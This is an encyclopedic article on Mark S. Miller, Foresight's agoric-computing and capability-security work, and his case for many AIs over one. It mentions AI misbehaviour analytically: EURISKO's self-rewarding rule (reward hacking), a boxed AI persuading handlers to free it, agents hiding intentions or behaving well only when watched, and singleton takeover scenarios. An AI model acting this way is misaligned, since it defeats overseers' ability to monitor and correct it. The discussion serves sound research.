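# Mark S. Miller at the Foresight Institute and the Intelligent Cooperation program

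## Miller, Foresight and market-based computing before 2017

Mark S. Miller is a computer scientist who works on computer security and on markets in which the traders are programs. Since the 1980s he has collaborated with people at the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies toward good uses and now funds research on AI safety. Foresight prefers a future with many AI systems, each limited by the others, to one with a single dominant system. Much of the reasoning behind that preference appears in papers Miller wrote in the 1980s with Eric Drexler, one of the institute's two founders.

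The Foresight Institute says Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in 1986. It first focused on nanotechnology, by which Drexler meant building things atom by atom with molecule-sized machines. He had described the idea in his book *Engines of Creation*, published the same year. According to MIT Technology Review, the founders' stated goal was to organize discussion of the technical and social effects of a change they thought was certain to come. Their first conference, in October 1989, brought 150 invited participants to Palo Alto. The institute gave less attention to AI in its early years. As editor of its newsletter *Foresight Update No 4* (1988), Peterson led with a plan to freeze tissue from endangered species and promised "AI Directions" for the next issue.

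Miller came to computational markets through his work as one of the architects of Xanadu, Ted Nelson's project for a worldwide library of linked documents in which authors would earn a royalty each time someone read their work. The software company Autodesk acquired the project in 1988 (IRList Digest, 1988), but seven years later Wolf (1995) described it in *The Curse of Xanadu* as the longest-running vaporware (software announced and never delivered) in the history of computing. Miller was at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center when he and Drexler published *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988). He later became the main designer of E and Dr. SES, programming languages for secure programs that run across many computers. He also served on the committee that sets the JavaScript standard, worked at Google as a research scientist, and became chief scientist of Agoric, a company named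 after the approach in the 1988 papers.

Miller's ties to Foresight are nearly as old as the institute. In the acknowledgments of *Markets and Computation*, he and Drexler date the start of their work to 1983 and thank Foresight, among other organizations, for making it possible. Peterson's October 1988 newsletter mentions a talk Miller gave on the subject that June, but he is not on that issue's list of Foresight's directors and advisors. According to *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990), Miller had donated 40 sets of the papers, and members could get one by sending in a stamped envelope. The notice also reported that Don Lavoie, an economist at George Mason University, had visited Miller and Drexler and now led a small group that hoped to use their methods to model the origin of money.

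Market-based computing was relevant to a nanotechnology group because Miller and Drexler expected molecular machines to lead to desktop computers more powerful than a billion mainframes of the 1980s, and nobody had a good plan for running such a computer. At the first conference, Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems asked the audience what anyone could do with a trillion processors and admitted that he had trouble imagining it, according to *1989*, the Foresight Institute's retrospective on the event. The 1990 newsletter described the papers as possibly relevant to that problem.

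The Foresight Institute's *Mark Miller*, a biography on its website, calls Miller a senior fellow but doesn't say when he became one or what his duties were. A second Foresight biography, *Mark S. Miller*, doesn't mention the title. The papers and newsletters are therefore better evidence of his early influence than the title. They show that Miller worked closely with one of the founders but held no listed office.

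### Programs that buy and sell

Miller and Drexler published three papers in a 1988 volume, *The Ecology of Computation*. They called their design agoric, from the Greek *agora*, a marketplace. They objected that operating systems allocate processor time and memory the way a planned economy allocates steel. A programmer writes a general rule in advance, without knowing what any particular job will be worth to the person waiting for it.

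In an agoric system, storage space and processor time have owners, who charge programs for using them. A program passes its costs on to the program or person it serves, and may add a royalty for its author. The final user pays the whole bill. If that user also owns the machine, the money returns to them, and any gain comes from the information in the prices.

Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering*, worked out how such a market could take over two standard jobs of an operating system. One is deciding which program runs next. Selling each slice of processor time to the highest bidder has an awkward flaw: a program that bids too low never runs, and a program that is not running cannot raise its bid. Their solution was a bid that climbs by itself. A program makes an opening bid *b* and chooses a rate *r* from those on offer, and after a wait of *t* its bid stands at

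*b* + *r* × *t*

A bid that starts at 2 units and rises by 1 unit per millisecond reaches 7 units after five milliseconds. The processor always goes to the highest bidder, but the winner pays only the second-highest bid, so a program gains nothing by guessing its rivals' bids. As long as the market price stays below some ceiling, every funded bid that keeps rising eventually wins.

The other job is clearing unused data out of memory, for which Drexler and Miller proposed charging programs rent. A program collects a fee for staying available from others that rely on it, and pays its rent from the proceeds. If nobody will pay, it runs out of money and loses its space. This handles a case that had troubled designers of large networks. Suppose several abandoned programs sit on different companies' machines, each holding a reference to the next in a ring. Each program looks needed from its own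 machine, and the companies may not trust one another enough to share what they know. Under the rent system the ring has no income, so its programs are removed without an inspection.

*Markets and Computation* illustrates the argument for prices over fixed rules with an example of two computers and two jobs. The faster computer has an extra processor for numerical work. A high-priority program that proves theorems would run slightly better on it, and a lower-priority simulation of fluid flow would run far better on it. A scheduler that goes by priority gives the fast machine to the theorem prover. In a market, the simulation bids almost nothing for the slow machine, which becomes cheap enough that the theorem prover takes it and leaves the fast one to the simulation. Neither program has any information about the other's work, only a price that reflects how much someone else would pay for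 the same machine. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made this argument about human economies, and Miller and Drexler name him as their main inspiration.

As evidence that simple programs could trade competently, Miller and Drexler cited laboratory auctions in which people traded meaningless tokens and could only bid and accept, yet quickly converged on the prices that are optimal in economic theory. Spencer Star had obtained similar efficiency from software traders with simple decision rules. Miller and Drexler accepted that bargaining and bookkeeping use computing time, and that for small programs this overhead would outweigh any benefit. They expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", much as a firm plans internally and trades with outsiders, and they left the right size of the islands to be found by experiment.

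Later experiments support the large-scale version of the idea more than the small-scale one. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992), in *Spawn*, built a working market for idle time on a network of workstations. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes an internal Google auction in which engineering teams bid for bundles of computing resources, with opening prices that depended on how heavily each pool of machines was used. The preliminary results showed several advantages over traditional methods. But the bidders were teams inside one company, whereas Miller and Drexler had in mind programs by authors who do not trust each other, bargaining over memory and processor time, which programs on ordinary computers still do not do.

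### Intelligence in a box

The papers' view of intelligence matters most for Miller's later writing on AI. In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Miller and Drexler imagine a box with a window through which someone presents problems and rewards solutions. A box of algae and fish will turn light into chemical energy and do little else, whatever the reward. A box with an intelligent person inside solves a much wider range of problems, and one with an industrial civilization inside, including Bell Labs, solves a vastly wider range still. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems that come from outside, a civilization has more of it than any of its members, although it has no single mind and, in Miller and Drexler's view, typically no goals of its own. Miller later made the stronger claim that civilization is already a superintelligence.

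Miller and Drexler's conclusion relies heavily on this definition, which measures what the box can do. Whether the results are good for people depends on who uses the box. Miller and Drexler assumed that people would use it, since human customers would be the ultimate source of the money in the system, and their conclusion is only as strong as that assumption.

Miller and Drexler knew of a reward system that had gone wrong in EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. EURISKO generated rules of thumb, rated them for "interestingness" and gave more processing time to those with high ratings. In one run, a rule reached the maximum rating by listing itself as a creator of other rules that had scored well. AI researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking. Lenat responded by preventing the program from modifying certain rules. Miller and Drexler thought this sacrificed too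 much of the program's ability to improve, and suggested replacing ratings with money. Each rule would pay for its processing and charge for its services. Since no rule could create money, a group of rules that only rewarded one another would run out of funds.

This is a neat fix for self-awarded prizes, but it does less to stop a program from deceiving a paying customer. Miller and Drexler listed fraud among the problems their markets would still have, along with monopoly and the underproduction of goods that benefit people whether or not they pay. They described many of their claims as initial hypotheses to test.

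### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A market of this kind collapses if one program can take another's money or tamper with its contents. Miller and Drexler wanted software that made theft impossible, rather than punishing it afterward as human societies do. They built on capabilities, an existing idea from operating systems. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a 2017 paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, traces the idea to work from 1966. An object capability is an unforgeable reference to a program object that both names the object and gives its holder the right to use it.

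Suppose someone uses a text editor to correct a letter. On an ordinary computer, the editor runs with all of that person's rights, so it could also open their tax records or delete their photographs, and it may do so if an attacker has tampered with it. In a capability system, the editor starts without access to any of the person's files. When the person selects the letter, the editor receives a reference to that file alone. Even if the editor contains the name of the tax file, it can't use the name to open the file. This is the principle of least authority, under which each program or person gets only the access needed for the task. Conventional systems can come close to this. In *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, a small launcher program opens the file first and passes along the open file instead of its name.

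In *Markets and Computation*, program A can have access to program B only if A had it when it was created, received it from a program that already had it, or created B. A person can therefore work out what damage a program could do by following its references to other programs.

The standard example of what goes wrong without such rules comes from Norm Hardy, a system architect after whom Foresight later named a prize. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, recorded statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and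 one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own right to access that file on behalf of a user who had no such right. The compiler held authority from two sources and could not indicate which one it was using. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users had good reasons to write to that directory and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

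With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file, and the user supplies a reference to the output file. A user without access to the billing file has no reference to it to supply. The programmer still has to use the right reference for each write. A faulty compiler could write debugging output over its own statistics, but it could not reach the billing file.

Capabilities have had a mixed reception. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017), written by an advocate, attributes the resistance partly to academic tribalism and partly to engineers' often healthy suspicion of novelty. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller and colleagues (2003) answered three technical objections: that capabilities are just the usual lists of permissions in another form, that they cannot stop a program from passing its access on, and that nobody can withdraw access once granted. They replied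 that critics had mixed up several different designs. They also argued that preventing confused deputies requires a system without "ambient authority", meaning rights that take effect without the program selecting them. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally proved that access control systems and object capabilities are fundamentally different. This supports Miller on the first objection, though a proof about models does not show how many real attacks the difference would stop.

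Secure references also let programs enter into agreements. *Markets and Computation* describes how a new program with no reputation can win customers by posting a cash bond as a guarantee of good work, under a contract with enforceable penalties. This comes close to what programmers now call a smart contract, an agreement written as a program that carries out its own terms. Foresight's biographies describe Miller as a pioneer of the field. The 1988 version still needed outsiders whom both sides trusted to hold the bond and judge the work. Code can hold and pay out money fairly easily, but judging the quality of work is much harder to automate. Miller's company Agoric offers a platform on which developers write smart contracts in JavaScript, mostly for financial services.

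## The 2017 case for many AIs instead of one

Miller applied these ideas to AI safety in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, his 2017 paper with Peterson and Allison Duettmann, who later became Foresight's president. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean machines that exceed people at all intellectual tasks. They argue that if such machines are coming, the world will be safer with many of them, serving different owners and running on computers that resist attack, than with one. They offered this as an option for discussion, not a finished policy.

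They argued mainly against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt mostly with the danger of a hard takeoff. In a hard takeoff, an AI becomes good at improving AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and a project with a small lead is soon far ahead of everyone else. Its AI can then disable its rivals and become a singleton, a single agent with lasting control over the world. What happens after that depends on the AI's goal. If its designers asked for paperclips, it might turn most of the solar system into paperclips, people included, without any malice. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay comparing worlds with one dominant AI and worlds with many, explains that this prospect makes alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people want) so urgent because there would be only one attempt. Bostrom concluded that people should work on giving the first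 AGI the right goal. Someone can accept his argument without wanting a world ruler, because it starts from a prediction that one is likely to emerge.

In the Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025), Miller said that reading Bostrom helped provoke his work with Peterson and Duettmann. He credited Bostrom with starting the conversation. Miller said he was exaggerating for clarity, but he understood Bostrom to be describing a permanent dictator and then asking wise philosophers to write the dictator's goals. He called this "a very totalitarian view of the future".

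Peterson and colleagues disagree with Bostrom about the facts less than that reaction suggests. They agree with him that a slow takeoff would be safer and that a hard takeoff is more likely. This is a problem for their argument, much of which works best if AGI arrives slowly.

### A superintelligence that already exists

Peterson and colleagues first argue that civilization, made up of people, institutions and machines, is already a superintelligence, which builds on the 1988 example of a civilization in a box. They add that machines will contribute a growing share of this intelligence, but that the whole will remain greater than any part. This second point is about a slow takeoff, in which AGI emerges among many parties, rather than a hard takeoff, in which one part outgrows the rest.

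They also count corporations and states as superintelligences. They say civilization has already shown that it can stay stable with superintelligences inside it, because it has lived with many of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and shares Bostrom's concern, had rejected the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an Arbital essay that they cite. He argued that a corporation beats any individual only at work that people can divide up. Boeing designs a better airliner than one engineer could, but a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have played little better than its strongest player. Corporations think no faster than their employees, can't redesign their employees' brains, and often have worse strategies than their own chief executives. An AI could run much faster, improve its own algorithms and make copies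 of itself that cooperate perfectly.

Bostrom also uses the word more strictly. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, he reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than today's human groups.

Yudkowsky's examples count more against corporations than against civilization as a whole. He concedes that the stock prices of large companies are efficient even though the companies are not, which is close to what Miller and Drexler said about markets. But his objection weakens the claim that history has tested civilization against superintelligence, because the institutions in that test ran at human speed and their staff would have refused to turn everyone into paperclips.

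Speed matters because it could make a small lead decisive. In Arbital's example, the leading AI thinks so fast that the second-best project, two months behind, cannot catch up. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives some reason to doubt this. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a project two months ahead would not finish training one before its rival reached the same starting point. However, changes to the software around a model can be faster, and an AI might learn to improve itself without retraining.

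Peterson and colleagues say that civilization has no goal, only a tendency to grow in some directions more than others. People join a voluntary exchange when they expect to benefit, so a society built on such exchanges tends toward Pareto-preferred changes, which leave at least one party better off and none worse off. They acknowledge that this tendency is imperfect. For example, a steel mill and its customer can both gain from a sale while the mill's smoke harms the neighbors.

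Miller told a Foresight Institute audience that until a few hundred years ago large institutions were mostly tools of oppression. He credits the improvement to inventions such as the rule of law, the separation of powers and double-entry bookkeeping. If he is right, having many powerful agents is not enough to produce good results, and his case for many AIs depends on whether similar rules can bind them.

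### From setting a goal to preventing a takeover

Peterson and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a good goal for a singleton before AGI arrives. Philosophers have disagreed for thousands of years about what people should want, and they may not settle the question by then. Peterson and colleagues also borrow a point from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought political theory advanced when theorists stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler.

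Their central argument is that if people can decide what the first AGI will try to do, they should also be able to stop it from taking over. They could then use the breakthrough to deploy many AIs at once, for different parties with different goals. No single AI could dominate, and most would do best by cooperating.

This is a good reply to Bostrom about the first AGI. If nobody can control that system, choosing a perfect goal for it won't help. And "don't seize control" looks like less to specify than everything people value.

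Peterson and colleagues' plan needs a first AGI that stays within limits, which may still be very hard to build. Yudkowsky had proposed something similar, a "Task AI" that carries out limited jobs instead of running the world, and called building one "insanely difficult". Peterson and colleagues quote him and agree, though they do so to show how hard it is to give an AI even partial values.

The inference is weaker for the second AGI. A team that can set its own system's goal cannot control what the next laboratory builds. A well-behaved singleton could stop a reckless competitor, but a restrained AI would need others' help to contain one. The leading team would also have to give up its advantage by sharing the technology, and being able to set its system's goal gives it no motive to do so. As evidence that some developers had that motive, the paper cites OpenAI, whose founders had pledged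 $1 billion to develop AI and distribute it widely. Sam Altman, its co-chair, expected many AIs to work together to stop the occasional bad actor.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares rogue AIs to human criminals, whom a mostly cooperative society can contain. A mostly cooperative society of AIs could likewise contain rogues if defense is at least as strong as attack. If attack is much stronger, the other AIs may be unable to contain even one rogue.

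### What constitutions show

Peterson and colleagues use the constitutions of the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as a model for restraining powerful agents. The American founders had to design an institution more capable than any person, out of people who would each want to do things that the public would not. They aimed to avoid tyranny rather than to write down the best possible goal for the institution, and they set its branches against one another even though this made it somewhat slower and less efficient. Peterson and colleagues call this "depessimizing", which means avoiding the worst outcomes and worrying much less about which of the others comes about. They say the US Constitution kept most of its integrity for 150 years and much of it until today.

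The examples show that divided power can last, but not how often it fails, since the paper selects constitutions that succeeded. AIs also differ from the people those constitutions restrain. A president who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers and officials to go along, and any of them may refuse, while an AI that can copy itself may not need anyone's agreement. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the founders knew human nature and had centuries of political history to draw on, while designers of AGI have less to go by.

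Recent critics have asked whether a balance among AIs would last. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* raises the worry that competition would erode alignment. An AI that spends some resources helping people will grow more slowly than one that spends everything on growth, so the second kind could come to dominate even if most AIs started out friendly. Shapira (2026), in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, likewise argues that the equilibrium would be lethal even with aligned superintelligence. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that a single AGI with an incentive to seize power could destabilize a whole group of them.

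The same essay that warns about competition also gives the best practical reason for preferring many AIs: people can learn from mistakes. Developers in 2015 could not have aligned GPT-4 at the first attempt, but they got reasonably good results after years of work on earlier systems. A singleton would end that process. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that nothing else could check a lone AI whose alignment was subtly wrong, but concedes that decentralization alone guarantees nothing. The erosion argument is the more serious threat to Miller's position because it requires only ordinary competition over a long time, without a hard takeoff or a rogue AI.

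### Secure computers as a precondition

Rules for AIs are only as reliable as the computers that enforce them. Even if the first AGI is securely contained, Peterson and colleagues expect that knowledge of how to build others will spread and that some people will release theirs. A released AGI could look for flaws in any system it encounters. If it can break into the software that holds property records or carries out contracts, it has no need to trade. The paper therefore treats computer security as a requirement for AI safety.

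It also claims that most of the necessary techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, including object capabilities, which Miller had spent his career on. The obstacle to adoption is that a software economy worth trillions of dollars is built on insecure foundations, and few companies have a reason to replace them. A small firm can follow the usual practices and count on attackers to prefer bigger targets. By the time it becomes a target, it can afford to manage the damage. The paper says a security mechanism that costs even 3% more is very unlikely to spread. A disaster wouldn't necessarily help, because frightened managers tend to put more money into the methods they already regard as best practice.

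As a way out, the paper proposes a genetic takeover, in which a new system grows inside the old one until people no longer need the old one. Personal computers displaced mainframes this way. They first did jobs that mainframes did not, and built up their own software before competing directly. The paper lists several candidates for a secure successor, including a version of Linux running on seL4 and a secure form of JavaScript, but none was widely used by 2017. The authors were more hopeful about blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain together, because attackers quickly drain any badly written program that holds money there. One such program, the DAO, lost $60 million worth of the currency ether. Ethereum's community then rewrote the ledger to undo the theft, and the authors considered this reversal a terrible precedent for smart contracts.

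seL4, a small operating system kernel, is their best example of software that seems secure. It has a formal proof of correctness and had withstood an attack by a team of professional testers. From such proofs they draw their boldest claim, that formally proven security does not depend on the attacker's intelligence. A proof covers every input the software could receive, so a cleverer attacker cannot find one that breaks the proven property. This is correct, but only while the proof's assumptions hold. An intelligent attacker would look for a way around them, through the hardware or through the people in charge.

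Bostrom had raised the second possibility, arguing that an AI on a secure, isolated computer might persuade its handlers to let it out even if it could communicate only by text. Peterson and colleagues could not rule this out, but they found "this degree of human gullibility" implausible and suggested experiments to measure it. They offered no evidence for their view. A proof about the kernel can't prevent such an escape, because a handler who releases the AI is using authority that the system correctly gave them.

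Miller and his coauthors worry more about hardware than software. A proof about software assumes that the chip does what its design says, but a manufacturer could build in a hidden trap door. They propose putting an open design on a reprogrammable chip and randomizing its layout, so that nobody could corrupt most copies without the change being visible under an electron microscope. However, they call this remedy hopelessly unadoptable because such chips would perform at least ten times worse.

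For dealings between any two parties, the paper adopts a model that Miller had presented with Bill Tulloh in 2016. A principal, meaning whoever makes a request, has six ways to align an agent's decisions with what the principal wants:

- select the agent, by controlling which people or programs may take part;
- inspect its internals, for instance by analyzing a program's code before running it;
- allow only the actions that the task requires, which is the principle of least authority;
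- explain the request clearly;
- reward cooperation;
- monitor the effects, and let the agent's reputation depend on them.

Each method covers some weaknesses of the others. For example, limits on access can't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs, but a reward for good work may make misuse unprofitable. Peterson and colleagues say the approach works whatever the agent's intelligence. That is plausible for limits on access but doubtful for most of the other methods, because a very capable agent could hide its intentions from an inspector or behave well only while someone is watching.

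### First strikes and worthless labor

To defend against microscopic weapons built with nanotechnology, the authors propose an "active shield", a network of devices that watch for attacks and for one another's malfunctions. Everyone would have to switch it on at the same time, but a country that was ready early might attack first, and others, fearing this, might attack that country before it was ready. The authors concede that they "see no simple answer" to this problem. They also say the finished shield would hold "an effective monopoly of force". No single party would control it, but a system with lasting power to enforce its rules on everyone is hard to distinguish from a singleton.

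A race toward one dominant AI creates a similar incentive to strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticizes plans for an American monopoly on superintelligence for assuming that China would not start a preventive war, and adds that a monopoly could empower dictators at home. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that also advertises Foresight's grants, lists constant takeover attempts as a risk of having many AIs and preemptive attack as a risk of having one. The danger of a first strike is therefore a weak reason to prefer one AI over many, or many over one.

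Peterson and colleagues also expect AGI to leave human labor with little or no economic value. Civilization serves people's interests because they have something to offer in exchange, so this concession affects the whole argument. They propose Drexler's "Inheritance Day", a one-time grant to every living person of an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trusts would release most of each share gradually, so people could live on the returns from a fast-growing economy without losing everything to early mistakes. The plan works only if AIs far more capable than the owners continue to respect their property.

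### Meetings, talks and a debate with Yudkowsky

Miller kept presenting the argument at Foresight, where he gave a talk in May 2018 titled *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*, a phrase from the paper. He also attended that year's strategy meeting on AGI, which focused on cooperation between great powers and included staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Yudkowsky's institute. The meeting's report, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues), lists him among 51 participants but not among the ten authors. One of its recommendations was to encourage the use of seL4. That matches Miller's views, but his presence doesn't prove that it came from him. Most of the other recommendations concern trust and coordination among governments and companies.

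A later talk, *Misdiagnosing AGI Risk*, aimed to separate real threats from misconceptions. The summary of a Foresight podcast on the same theme, *Paperclips and Pyramids*, cites the paperclip scenario as a misconception and describes unchecked power in one entity as the more pressing concern. The 2017 paper, by contrast, had called the worries behind the paperclip story valid. According to the podcast summary, Miller also thinks that spreading power widely is not enough, and that institutions must divide it so that the parts can restrain one another.

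Miller and Yudkowsky eventually debated the matter for four hours, with Peterson moderating. The Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* says they began with similar premises and reached opposite conclusions. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Yudkowsky wants an international treaty banning the building of superintelligence, while Miller thinks a pause would increase the risk of a singleton, which he regards as the greatest danger. They also discussed nuclear arms control. Miller's paper partly credits non-proliferation treaties for the absence of nuclear war since 1945, but it notes that inspectors can see nuclear facilities from space, while a cyberattack leaves no comparable physical trace.

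## The Intelligent Cooperation group, its book, workshops and prize

After the 2017 paper, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann began a book on the same themes and tried out the draft on an audience as they wrote it. Foresight set up a group called Intelligent Cooperation for researchers, programmers and entrepreneurs working on AI, cryptography and blockchains. *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*, Foresight's summary of the first session, describes a plan to meet monthly for talks based on the book's chapters.

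The group probably started in January or early February 2021. *Intelligent Cooperation* (King, 2021), a report on the year's seminars, dates the first session to 18 May but lists it before one on 8 February. Another session has the same May date, so the first session's date looks like a copying error. The group soon met more often than planned, with sessions on 24 dates by the end of November.

At the first session, Miller repeated the 2017 paper's argument about computer security. He called the world's software "insecurable" and expected AI programs to start probing every system for flaws before long. He also saw blockchains as a low-risk place to try new forms of governance, where most experiments would fail but wouldn't kill anyone. When someone asked where people were already using smart contracts, the answer was finance, digital collectibles and "not much else… yet".

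On 8 February Miller spoke about "paretotropism", a word modeled on phototropism, the tendency of plants to grow toward light. He thinks civilization tends to grow toward Pareto-preferred changes, and that inventions can strengthen the tendency. Where one party can gain only at another's expense, each has reason to expect a fight and to strike first. Escrow can turn some of these standoffs into trades, because a buyer and a seller who distrust each other can have a third party hold the money until the goods arrive.

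The economist Alex Tabarrok presented a more elaborate contract, meant for goods that benefit people whether or not they pay. Suppose 100 people would each get $15 of value from a new program that costs $1,000 to write. Under an ordinary assurance contract, each pledges $10 and pays only if all 100 pledge. Tabarrok's "dominant" version adds a refund bonus of, say, $1, which the organizer pays to everyone who pledged if the pledges fall short. Each person who pledges ends up $5 better off if the project succeeds and $1 better off if it fails, while anyone who holds out gets nothing because the project can't go ahead without them. In an experiment Tabarrok described, refund bonuses raised the success rate by 20–50%. The incentive to pledge is weaker if the project needs only 80 pledges, since a person who expects 80 others to pledge can get the program free by staying out.

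Two later speakers gave reasons to doubt that contracts alone would work on AIs. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto pointed out that no contract can cover every situation. A hired worker who meets an obstacle the contract doesn't mention will imagine what an impartial onlooker would think of someone who knocked it over, and go around it. Hadfield concluded that AIs will need something like the shared norms that guide the worker. Peter Norvig, coauthor of a standard AI textbook, agreed with Miller that people already live among nonhuman entities such as corporations and governments, but he thought the danger lay in how much faster AI could change. That difference in speed is also the weak point in the comparison Miller and his coauthors drew in 2017.

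### *Gaming the Future*

The book came out in 2022 as *Gaming the Future*, in a 182-page print edition and on Substack. Foresight Institute's web page for the book lists three questions: how civilization can cooperate better, how it can defend itself better, and how it can do both once AIs take part.

On cooperation, the authors again favor voluntary exchange as a way to serve many goals at once. They want to make it cheaper and expand it, mainly through smart contracts.

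Their chapters on defense deal with technologies that could make mass killing easy. The authors fear that responding with a state strong enough to watch everyone would create more problems than it solved. They prefer monitoring by many parties who also monitor one another, and computers that are secure at every level from the chip to the screen.

On AI, the book repeats the claim that civilization is already a superintelligence and proposes admitting AIs as new participants under the same voluntary rules. It doesn't guarantee that this will happen, and concedes that a winner-takes-all race to expand first could decide the outcome instead.

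In October 2024, Duettmann began posting a simplified version of *Gaming the Future* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers (Duettmann, 2024). This version is more cautious about technology than the original and more confident that AI will matter. Foresight Institute's *2. OVERVIEW*, a chapter of the Substack edition, states that blockchain "makes institutions incorruptible" and that smart contracts "democratize the right of contract". Duettmann's summary drops the blockchain claim and says only that smart contracts "might" democratize that right. It also changes the statement that some future participants "may" have artificial minds to say that they "will".

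Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, the revision's second chapter, explains how a world with many powers might stay that way. Powers that only watch one another can slow a takeover, but the chapter asks for an arrangement that corrects itself, in which any grab for power makes the others combine against it. The model is the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. After ruinous fighting to impose their religion on one another, rulers agreed to let each decide for its own territory. The treaty gave guarantor powers a duty to defend the settlement, and any injured party could call on them. (Duettmann names France and Spain as the guarantors, but they were France and Sweden.) Scholars of international relations call the general principle collective security, meaning that each member treats a threat to one as a threat to all.

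The mechanism requires enough parties to act together before one grows too strong. Suppose ten parties start out equally strong and one triples its strength. The other nine still outweigh it three to one if they all act. If only three act, they merely match it, and each of the nine would rather leave the effort and danger to the others. If the growing party reaches ten times its original strength before the others agree on anything, even all nine together are too weak.

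The history after 1648 fits this fairly well. France, one of the guarantors, seized Strasbourg in 1681 and invaded the Rhineland in 1688. A coalition formed to contain it, but the war lasted nine years and France kept Strasbourg. Collective security worked slowly and in part against an opponent whose armies moved at the same speed as everyone else's.

Nathan Helm-Burger, a LessWrong reader who thought the chapter's voluntary contracts might be humanity's best hope, also worried mainly about speed. A system that needs agreement from a huge number of very different parties must spread quickly to be useful, and Helm-Burger called this a key weak point. Helm-Burger suggested having language models explain a proposed agreement to each person individually. This would help people who hesitate because they don't understand the terms, but it wouldn't persuade a government or company that understands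 the terms and expects to win the race.

The revision attracted little other debate on the forum. About nine months after publication, its eight posts had twelve comments in total, and the chapter on AI had one. All five people whose praise appears on Foresight's page for the book had spoken at the group's seminars or its first workshop, so their praise is not independent evidence of the book's quality.

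### Three workshops

Miller hosted and chaired that two-day workshop in October 2022 at the San Francisco office of the investment firm Fifty Years. Duettmann and King report in *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop* that its topics came from the book. Participants heard 18 short talks and then split into groups to design projects. In his own talk, Miller argued that people solve problems through institutions, and that those institutions now run on extremely insecure computers. He said the human effort an attack takes had so far limited the damage, but AI was already changing that.

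The groups produced seven proposals, most of them with an estimate of the cost, a timetable and a way to tell whether the project had worked. They varied enormously in ambition. One was a method for couples and housemates to settle disagreements by putting dollar values on what they want, which one couple had reportedly used for over a decade. Another was a market in predictions about which current research experts would value a hundred years from now, with $100 million to spend on the scientists it favored. The others were:

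- joint training of AI models by people who keep their data private;
- "digital ghosts", chatbots that imitate a busy or dead person, or a whole group;
- a tool to help officials choose and explain their policies;
- a Windfall Trust to hold and distribute a share of any astronomical profits from AI;
- the Norm Hardy Prize, from a working group that included Miller.

The Windfall Trust and the "Inheritance Day" in the 2017 paper both address how people would live if their labor lost its value. The Trust depends on AI companies promising money in advance, while Inheritance Day would divide resources that nobody yet owns.

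Miller co-chaired the next workshop with Peterson and Duettmann in July 2023 at the Internet Archive in San Francisco. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller say in *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (2023) that they invited sixty researchers, engineers and funders. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told attendees that existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, deliberately train some misaligned models to test its methods, and spend 20% of its computing power on the effort. Leike asked the audience to look for flaws in the plan.

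In an onstage interview, Miller compared large software systems with large societies, as Hayek's work had led him to do since the 1980s. He suggested that designers of institutions for AIs should study how intelligence emerges from human institutions. His model was James Madison, a principal author of the US Constitution, who in Miller's view had worked on an alignment problem by dividing power. Leike described how one company might make its own superintelligence trustworthy, whereas Miller described how to live with powerful agents that nobody fully trusts. The two projects are compatible, and Miller's needs Leike's to succeed at least in part, because Miller's 2017 plan depends on the first AGI staying within limits.

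Participants voted on the second day's projects, and three won. One would use AI to turn text, podcasts and videos into maps of the arguments they contain. Another was a personal AI assistant that protects its user's privacy, either by adapting an existing model on the user's own machine or by training a new one with differential privacy, which adds noise so that the model reveals little about any individual. The third was a plan to study and prevent collusion among AIs.

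Miller's company, Agoric, helped sponsor the workshop and also sponsored the Norm Hardy Prize. The sponsors' money helped junior researchers attend the workshop. But Agoric's business is smart contracts, which the book recommends as a tool for civilization, so the company had a commercial interest in the ideas that Miller, its chief scientist, was promoting.

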